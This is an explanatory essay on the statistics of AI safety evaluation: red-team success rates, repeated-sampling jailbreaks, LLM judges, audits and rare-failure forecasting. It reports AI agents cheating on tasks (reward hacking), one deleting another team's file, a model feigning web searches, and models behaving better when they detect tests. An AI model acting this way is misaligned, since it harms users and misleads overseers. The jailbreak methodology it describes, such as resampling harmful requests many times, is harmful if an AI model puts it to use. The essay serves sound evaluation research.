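Skill can matter even more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security startup, includes figures from an open contest in November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of these messages (2.8%) got past a model's safeguards. But only 1,179 participants (26%) had any success. If every message had had a 2.8% chance of success, a 74% failure rate would mean that participants typically stopped after about 11 messages, but they sent more than 1,200 on average. The unsuccessful participants must have given up early, been much less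 skilled or chosen harder targets, so a different group of participants would have produced a different break rate on the same models.

### What one confirmed finding proves

A red-team finding that others can reproduce proves that the failure can happen under the test's conditions, such as the model version, its settings and the tools it could use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof". The paper criticises how researchers compare attack success rates, but exempts work that only looks for examples.

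In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) measures the strength of red-team evidence by how much it should change the odds of a claim. Suppose a system that was incapable of a failure would still produce a false finding 1% of the time. A reproduced finding then multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the failure by about 100. The same finding is weak evidence about frequency. One failure in a test of 520 prompts slightly less than doubles the odds that the system fails once in 10,000 prompts rather than once in 20,000.

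The finding also doesn't show who would encounter the failure. If the tester needed a dozen planned messages, ordinary users might never come across it. Real attackers might not either until somebody posts the method online, but then they could use it every day. The failure rate among attackers would then jump without any change to the system.

Reviewers at the company with a million conversations a month can use a red-team finding to decide what to search for in the logs. The finding itself does not raise the minimum failure rate of 0.12%, because the tester's conversation was not one of the million.

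### A 1% chance, tried 100 times

Red teams often summarise their results as an *attack success rate*. This can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that testers achieve, where a goal is something they want the system to do. The difference matters because testers can try each goal many times. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

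1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, the same system can have any of these success rates:

| Attempts allowed per goal | Goals achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict how often repeated attempts will succeed. Suppose one chatbot always complies with 20 out of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any of the 100 each time it is asked. The average success rate per attempt is 20% for both. After 49 attempts at each request, testers would have succeeded with 20 requests on the first chatbot and almost certainly with all 100 on the second.

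Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is an estimate, so researchers first have to define what it estimates. They propose doing this with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts. One is a rule for deciding whether a response counts as a success. Another is a distribution over goals, meaning which goals are possible and how likely each one is. The last is the conditions of the attack, including what attackers know and what resources they have. The researcher must also say how to combine repeated attempts at one goal. For a goal drawn at random from the distribution, the two most common quantities are

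one-attempt rate = P(the response is a success)

K-attempt rate = P(at least one of K responses is a success)

If the tested requests had the same distribution as the harmful requests people actually send, the one-attempt rate would be the target failure rate for those requests. Researchers usually test a list of requests that somebody wrote, so they measure the rate for that list.

Two success rates are worth comparing if they meet two conditions. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would not fix that comparison. The second is *measurement validity*, which requires each rate to be a sound measurement of the quantity it is meant to estimate.

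### The repeated-sampling experiment

A published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta, fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported that their method achieved 89% of goals and a rival method 31%. The rival method altered each request and got one response. Huang and colleagues' method left the request unchanged but generated 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the goal counted as achieved if a separate judge accepted it. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given the rival method 392 attempts too, using the altered requests it had produced along the way.

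They then ran their own experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, generating 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under every setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

The explanation is the same as for the two chatbots above. More randomness reduced the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before. A request with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. Huang and colleagues had concluded that certain settings made the models more vulnerable, but most of the effect came from combining random settings with many attempts.

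Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether attack methods work better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 methods with about 50 attempts per goal, but had compared them with a single attempt at the unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method achieved 88% of goals, and many others achieved less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues achieved 83% by sending each unaltered request 50 times at a very random setting. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is not reliable. Still, anyone who claims to have a better attack should show that it achieves more than 50 attempts at the unaltered request.

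### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Some test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They reported success rates of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests, which they took as evidence that the models were violating OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, might violate it in seven and would not in two.

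Researchers also have to judge the responses, and they usually do this with software. Like the chatbot company's reviewers, the software can miss successful attacks and wrongly flag other responses. When successful attacks are rare, most of the reported ones may be false alarms. If the true success rate is 1% and the software detects 90% of successful attacks but wrongly flags 5% of other responses, the reported rate will be about 5.9%.

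Using the same judge for every model doesn't solve this, because the judge may make different errors on each. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. It still reports success rates of 46% and 60%, because it misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. They also cite an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues on two of Anthropic's models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

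*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews how 76 red-teaming papers define harm. Only five papers developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging software.

They then applied eight automated evaluators from those papers to identical responses. They used AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, to test Llama 2 and Llama 3 with two attacks, one that altered the request and one that altered the model itself. This produced 2,080 responses. For the first attack, one of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 responses by hand. The success rates for that attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable:

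| Who judged | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had counted as successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator had not counted, nearly all of them refusals. The tool checks only the response, not the request, and seems to have reacted to mentions of bombs in the refusals.

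Other disagreements were about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as a parody. The choice of cut-off also affected the success rate. For one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 or more and 1.3% counting only 5s.

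The human labels come from one person who could not check every claim, so they are not definitive. But the evaluators' disagreement doesn't depend on those labels. All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and accepted 10, so the comparison between the models depended on the other 112. Large differences depended less on the choice of evaluator. Every evaluator found that altering the model worked better than altering the request, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

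### When a search finds nothing

A test that finds no failures can set an upper limit on the failure rate. For n independent prompts, the 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which the test would have only a 5% chance of finding none. This limit is roughly 3/n. Kaur calculates that it is 0.57%, or about one in 174, for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench.

That is useful for common failures but not for rare ones. The table shows how often a test would find no failures in a system that fails at the stated rate.

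| True failure rate | 520 prompts find nothing | 2,100 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to make this less than 5% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 98% | 299,572 |

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough for a failure rate of 1%, and none is large enough for 0.1%. These failure rates are assumed, so the comparison doesn't measure the safety of any model.

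She also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it drops only to about 44%.

Kaur writes that, at a 1% failure rate, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. But a model that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in that test, so both results suggest a lower rate. Her comparison therefore doesn't show that a clean test can outweigh proof that a dangerous failure is possible.

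The limit of 0.57% also assumes that the prompts are independent, but many test sets contain families of similar prompts. With ten prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's formula makes the 520 prompts equivalent to about 274 independent ones. Repeated responses to one prompt cause the same problem. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response in 4 of 328 cases, or 1.2%, but the company had generated five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

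Skilled red-teamers use what they learn from each prompt to write the next, so their prompts are not independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts. Suppose five teams each spend a month attacking a system and find nothing. The 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that a sixth team would succeed is 45%. It would take 59 campaigns that find nothing to bring this limit below 5%.

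These limits apply only to a sixth team with skill, time, tools and access similar to those of the first five. The same restriction applies to limits based on hours of testing. If testers find nothing in 1,000 hours, and findings occur at a constant average rate, the 95% upper limit is about three findings per 1,000 hours. Attackers who together spend 100,000 hours could still find about 300. A group that knows a technique the testers had never heard of could find many more, and the testers' result puts no limit on how many.

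A company can learn more from a red-team search that finds nothing if it knows how good the team is at finding flaws. Kaur recommends a *positive control*, in which the team also attacks a model known to have the flaw. Suppose campaigns succeed against 90% of models that have an unacceptable flaw and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model (90%) as against an unacceptable one (10%). A test using a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

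A high attack success rate alone doesn't make a red team informative. If its campaigns succeeded against 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign would be only 1.5 times as likely against an acceptable model as against an unacceptable one. The calculation also fails if the model being tested detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, because the model used as the positive control may not have done the same.

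Even a large, clean test can't show how a model performs in real use without an assumption connecting test results to real use. The test prompts might all concern weapons, while users ask about medicines. Kaur found that prompts in two popular test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the test sets could still resemble what real attackers send.

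### Giving every model the same test

Red-team rates are most useful for comparing models on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same rules for judging success. This comparison doesn't require knowing how likely a user or attacker is to encounter each task, as long as the claim is only about those tasks.

Gray Swan's tracker, which launched in December 2026, is a good example. Its researchers run each new model on benchmarks that they keep private, so that developers can't train on the answers. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these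 results among others:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats can't show how a model would behave in a new scenario. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%. The table shows that it cheated less than Grok 4.7 on these tasks, but a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance. Because every model faced the same scenarios, an analyst could compare them scenario by scenario, which would usually be more precise than comparing averages.

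Nobody knows how often users give agents tasks like these, so the scores are not estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Even the ranking of models could change with a different mix of tasks. Suppose model A cheats in 10% of coding tasks and no office tasks, while model B cheats in no coding tasks and 5% of office tasks. If both kinds of task count equally, A looks worse, at 5% against 2.5%. For a customer whose tasks are 90% office work and 10% coding, A cheats 1% of the time and B 4.5%.

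The ranking also varies by hazard. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's at avoiding cheating, but Faisal notes that they were among the strongest at resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a particular set of tests. Developers who make such a claim should therefore name the tests.

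The difference between two models can look larger or smaller depending on the number of attempts. For its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, Gray Swan reports the chance of a break within one attempt as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, a fourfold difference. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 51% of the time against the first model and 95% against the second, less than a twofold difference. Neither model would be very secure against an attacker who can keep trying.

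A fixed test can still be unfair if its creators chose attacks because they worked on one of the models. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally secure, and each is vulnerable to its own random 5% of attacks. Testers try 1,000 attacks on the old model and keep the 50 that work. All 50 then work on the old model but only two or three work on the new one, so the new model looks 20 times as secure. Gray Swan gets attacks for its tests from public contests, so its comparisons could have this bias if participants developed the attacks against only some of the models. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the attacks before they see how any of the compared models respond.

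## Checks that use random sampling

The selection probabilities in a random sample are known because the person who draws the sample sets them. OpenAI researchers have tested how much this matters in practice by predicting the same failure rates from random samples and from adversarial ones.

### Predicting failure rates before a release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to predict how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave after release. They drew user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the previous model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After release, the same graders checked real conversations with the new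 model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

The rival predictions came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail on these prompts far more often than in ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert the results into estimates for ordinary use. For each category, they fitted a line (on logarithmic scales) relating three earlier models' scores on the prompts to their real failure rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. They could do this for only nine categories, all prohibited content. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies.

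| Category | Actual rate | Predicted from random sample | Predicted from adversarial prompts | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | Random |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | Adversarial |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | Random |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | Random |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | Adversarial |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | Random |
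| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | Random |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | Random |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | Adversarial |

The random sample gave a closer prediction than the adversarial prompts in six of the nine categories. Williams and colleagues mostly describe errors as factors, so predicting either half or double the actual rate is an error of 2. The random sample's errors ranged from 1.0 to 3.5. The adversarial prompts' errors were 2.1 or less in seven categories, but about 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and more than 30 for extremism.

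For their formal test, the researchers used a score called the *negative log-likelihood*:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the predicted rate and K is the number of failures the graders found in N real replies. A lower score means the prediction made the actual result less surprising. The random sample had the better average score, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected a mistake in the adversarial predictions after seeing the results. The correction improved those predictions.

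The predictions based on adversarial prompts were far off in two categories, both of which had test results of zero. GPT-5.4 hadn't failed on any of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and no model had failed on any of the prompts about extremism, so the fitted lines were based on little information. In the other seven categories, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the adversarial prompts was between about 60 times its real rate (for sexual content) and about 1,200 times (for violence), so an analyst can't convert adversarial results into real failure rates by dividing them all by the same number.

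The adversarial prompts did better on harassment, violence and self-harm, whose real rates had changed little since the previous model, GPT-5.2. The random sample did better in all four categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across three releases, it also correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 changes of at least that size, compared with 7 for the adversarial prompts.

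On average across all 20 categories, the simulation was only about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed and that their simulation had a consistent bias. The simulation was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers repeated the simulation with prompts from GPT-5.4's own conversations. The largest errors remained, so the age of the original prompts was not the main cause. The researchers attribute the errors to differences between the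 simulation's software and the live product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

Williams and colleagues also argue that simulated conversations are more realistic because models can't easily recognise them as tests. A detector classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. This difference probably doesn't explain the results in the table, because the Challenging Prompts also came from real users and the researchers did not include them among the traditional tests in this comparison.

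The same graders judged the study's replies before and after release, so any mistake they made both times would not show up as a prediction error, even in a bigger sample. For self-harm, the graders found 3.7 failures per 100,000 real replies. If they wrongly flagged one good reply in 50,000, more than half of those failures would be false alarms.

### Auditing the unreported conversations

The chatbot company with 2,000 reports can do a *random audit*, in which reviewers read conversations drawn at random with known probability. It doesn't need a simulation, because the conversations it wants to know about have already happened. The reviewers have read every reported conversation, so they only need to sample from the other 998,000.

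Suppose the reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 10 failures. That 1% rate implies about 9,980 unreported failures. Adding the 1,200 reported ones gives 11,180, or a total failure rate of 1.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the unreported rate is 0.48% to 1.83%, so the total rate is between about 0.6% and 1.9%. Reading a thousandth of the traffic has narrowed the range from the worst-case bounds of 0.12% and 99.92%.

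The audit also replaces the guessed selection ratio in the sensitivity analysis with an estimate. Users reported 1,200 of an estimated 11,180 failures, or about one in nine, which gives a ratio of about 130, with a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 250. The company can now defend the claim that fewer than 3% of conversations fail, which requires a ratio above 48.5. It still can't defend a claim of "fewer than 1%", which requires a ratio above 148.5, because that value is inside the interval. Even an audit four times as large might not be enough. If reviewers found 40 failures in 4,000 conversations, the total rate would be between about 0.8% and 1.5%.

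If the reviewers found no failures in their 1,000 conversations, there could still be many in the rest. As with a red-team test that finds nothing, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n (the *rule of three*). For 1,000 conversations, the upper limit is 0.3% for the unreported rate and about 0.42% for the total rate, so users would have reported at least 29% of failures. In the low-failure world, where 1,800 failures went unreported, reviewers checking 1,000 conversations would find none of them about one time in six.

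A company looking for new kinds of failure needs a larger sample than the rule of three suggests, because reviewers may not recognise a single example as part of a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in their audit, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to detect anything that happened in at least 0.0029% of them. The rule of three would have given a limit about seven times lower.

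### Combining reports with an audit

Adding a random sample to a set of voluntary reports is a form of *two-phase sampling*. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, propose it for places such as retirement homes, where people with symptoms are more likely to volunteer for a disease test. Once voluntary testing has closed for the day, staff also test a small random sample of residents. The estimate is

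total cases = cases found by voluntary tests + (cases found only by the random sample) / ψ

where ψ is each resident's chance of being in the random sample. For the company's audit, ψ is 1,000/998,000, so the formula gives 1,200 + 9,980 = 11,180 failures, as before. Nobody has to assume anything about who volunteers, because the formula counts the volunteers' cases without using them to estimate anyone else's.

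The voluntary tests also make the estimate more precise, because the cases they find add no sampling error. In Lyles and colleagues' simulations, volunteers accounted for about 55% of cases, and the combined estimate was far more precise than the random sample alone. The company would gain much less, because its users report only about 11% of failures. Its margin of error would be about 5% smaller than if the reviewers ignored the reports and sampled from all one million conversations. According to Lyles and colleagues' variance formula, the reviewers would have to read about 9,900 unreported conversations to estimate the failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points.

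Auditors can get more from the same number of reviews by oversampling risky cases, as long as they know each case's chance of selection. Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that an item's chance of selection is proportional to

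views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from a safety classifier, and ε is a small positive number that gives every item some chance of selection. The analyst then reweights the sample to correct for the oversampling. If the classifier misses a kind of harmful content, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, because that content can still enter the sample.

Suppose a classifier rates 50,000 of the company's unreported conversations as risky. Reviewers read 500 of these and 500 of the other 948,000, and find 80 failures in the risky group and one in the low-risk group. Each risky conversation they read stands for 100 and each low-risk one for 1,896, so the estimate is 80 × 100 + 1 × 1,896 = 9,896 unreported failures. The margin of error is about a third smaller than it would be if they had read 1,000 conversations chosen with equal probability. But most of the remaining uncertainty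 comes from the single failure in the low-risk group. If the reviewers had found two there, the estimate would have been almost 1,900 higher.

Dobi and colleagues found that the share of views that went to harmful content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how misleading the reports would have been. Still, the finding is rare direct evidence, from a company with both kinds of data, that reports are a poor substitute for a random sample.

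### When a language model does the judging

Human review is slow and expensive, so companies increasingly use a language model as the judge. Dobi and colleagues report that this made Pinterest's labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper. But as in red-team tests, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms when failures are rare. The table shows this for a case where 1% of conversations are failures and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

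| | Failures | Good conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 900 | 990 | 1,890 |

Slightly more than half of the flags are false, and the apparent failure rate is 1.89%. The correction that Stoye gives for medical tests, known as the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, recovers the true rate:

(0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0089 / 0.89 = 1%

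The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the same number of flags would give a corrected rate of 0.44%, and if it were 99.5%, they would give 1.6%. Sensitivity matters much less, since changing it to 85% or 95% would move the estimate only to 1.06% or 0.95%. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues design their judge's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms.

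To measure the specificity, people have to check some of the judge's verdicts. Suppose they check 1,000 good conversations and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is 0.48% to 1.83%, so the corrected failure rate could be from about 0.07% to 1.6%. The company would have learned at least as much by having those people read 1,000 random conversations and count the failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals that include uncertainty about the judge as well as the usual sampling error.

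The company can avoid the correction by using the judge only to decide which conversations people read. Reviewers would sample flagged and unflagged conversations at known rates, as in the example with the risk classifier, and count only the failures they confirmed themselves. The judge's mistakes would then make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

A result is especially hard to interpret when the judge flags no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one set of conversations it flagged none. The paper argues that such a result can't put an upper limit on the true failure rate without human data. If the judge were known to catch at least 20% of failures, 1,000 unflagged conversations would put that limit at about 1.5%. But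 a judge that catches 20% of failures overall might catch none of the kind that occur in a particular set.

Developers also need to check the judge separately for each model they compare. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), when two models are nearly tied, even a small uncorrected bias can make the worse one look better.

### Bounds for a judge of uncertain accuracy

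Often a company knows only that its judge is *at least* so accurate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show which failure rates remain possible in that case. Let w be the share of conversations that the judge flags, a its minimum sensitivity and b its minimum specificity. The judge flags at least a share a of the failures, so w can't be less than a times the failure rate. It also flags at most all of the failures and a share 1 − b of the good conversations. Rearranging these two conditions gives

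(w + b − 1) / b ≤ failure rate ≤ w / a

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. If the judge flags 1.89% of conversations, its sensitivity is at least 85% and its specificity is at least 98.5%, the failure rate is between 0.4% and 2.2%. If the company can vouch only for a specificity of at least 98%, the lower limit is zero, because every flag could be a false alarm.

Setting maximum values for the judge's accuracy narrows the range further. Suppose the sensitivity is between 85% and 95% and the specificity is between 98.5% and 99.5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives results from 0.4%, with the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity, to 1.6%, with the lowest sensitivity and highest specificity.

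Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tried their bounds on 1,000 responses that experts had labelled as toxic or not. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them as toxic, with a sensitivity of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. The bounds on the toxic share were 49.7% and 70.7%, and the true share was 65.0%. When they allowed for sampling error in the two accuracy figures, the bounds widened to 46.8% and 74.4%. The method worked well here because toxic responses were common. If only 1% of responses had been toxic, GPT-4 with the same accuracy would have flagged about 13.6% of them, and the bounds before allowing for sampling error would have been 0.8% and 17%.

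Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Adding labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 did not narrow GPT-4's bounds at all. The researchers also prove that if nobody has checked the judges against the truth, any failure rate from 0 to 100% is possible, however many judges agree. Language models learn from similar data and may all make the same mistakes.

The experts who check a judge can also be wrong. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives bounds for the equivalent medical problem, in which doctors measure a new test's accuracy against an older, imperfect test.

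### Failures too rare for an audit

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such rates from much smaller samples. Their methods use the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that has never caused a failure may still have a small probability of causing one.

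In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) draw a random set of prompts and estimate the probability p that each one produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that among the riskiest prompts these scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

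For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in prompts then cuts the distance to certainty by a third. The method predicts 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve did worse. It was off by a factor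 of about 250 on average and too low 72% of the time.

For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because that takes much less compute than generating and judging thousands of answers. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated repeated answers and searched them for keywords. The average error in that test was a factor of only about 1.5.

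Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make it cheaper to estimate the probability for a single prompt. They use *importance sampling*, which is reweighting applied to a model's answers. By altering the model's internal activity, they create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then sample k answers from the unsafe version and calculate

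probability of harm ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the unsafe version's. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each harmful answer, each one counts as 0.001. Fifty harmful answers in 500 would then imply a probability of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

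Angell and colleagues, unlike a company with user reports, can calculate the weights exactly because they can read both probabilities from the models. They tested the method on five open models with 313 harmful requests, and on two of those models with ordinary questions that might elicit flattery or invented facts. The estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

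Small changes in wording greatly affected how likely a model was to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. With the most effective of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

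To predict the risk from new prompts, the researchers randomly divided their 7,725 rewordings into two groups. They used the smaller group, with 30% of the prompts, to estimate the share F(τ) whose probability of harm is no higher than a threshold τ. If n new prompts come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

These predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%. But this was a fairly easy test, because rewordings of the same request could be in both groups.

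Both methods estimate risk for a stated distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues used a language model to write all the prompts in their misuse experiments. They assume that prompts after release will come from the same distribution as those in the test, but real attackers change their prompts in response to what works. Angell and colleagues used existing lists of requests and suggest modelling ordinary users' prompts as a next step. Their method also requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognise a harmful answer. Neither study estimates how often a failure happens among real users, which would require a random sample of what those users ask.

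### Limits of random audits

Privacy rules often prevent auditors from sampling every conversation. For their ChatGPT predictions, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, software developers' traffic and any conversation with an attached file. If auditors couldn't sample a fifth of the chatbot company's conversations and the failure rate in the rest was 1.1%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the excluded conversations failed, to 20.9%, if all of them did. To get a narrower range, the company would have to assume something about how the excluded conversations differ from the others.

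Outsiders usually can't sample a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by repeating their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, they were right about which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than guessing. The researchers don't know whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models.

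Reviewing time is another obstacle. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each conversation, reading the 9,900 needed for a margin of 0.2 percentage points would take 1,650 hours. The company would need about 1,650 more hours for each language or type of customer it wanted to measure equally well.

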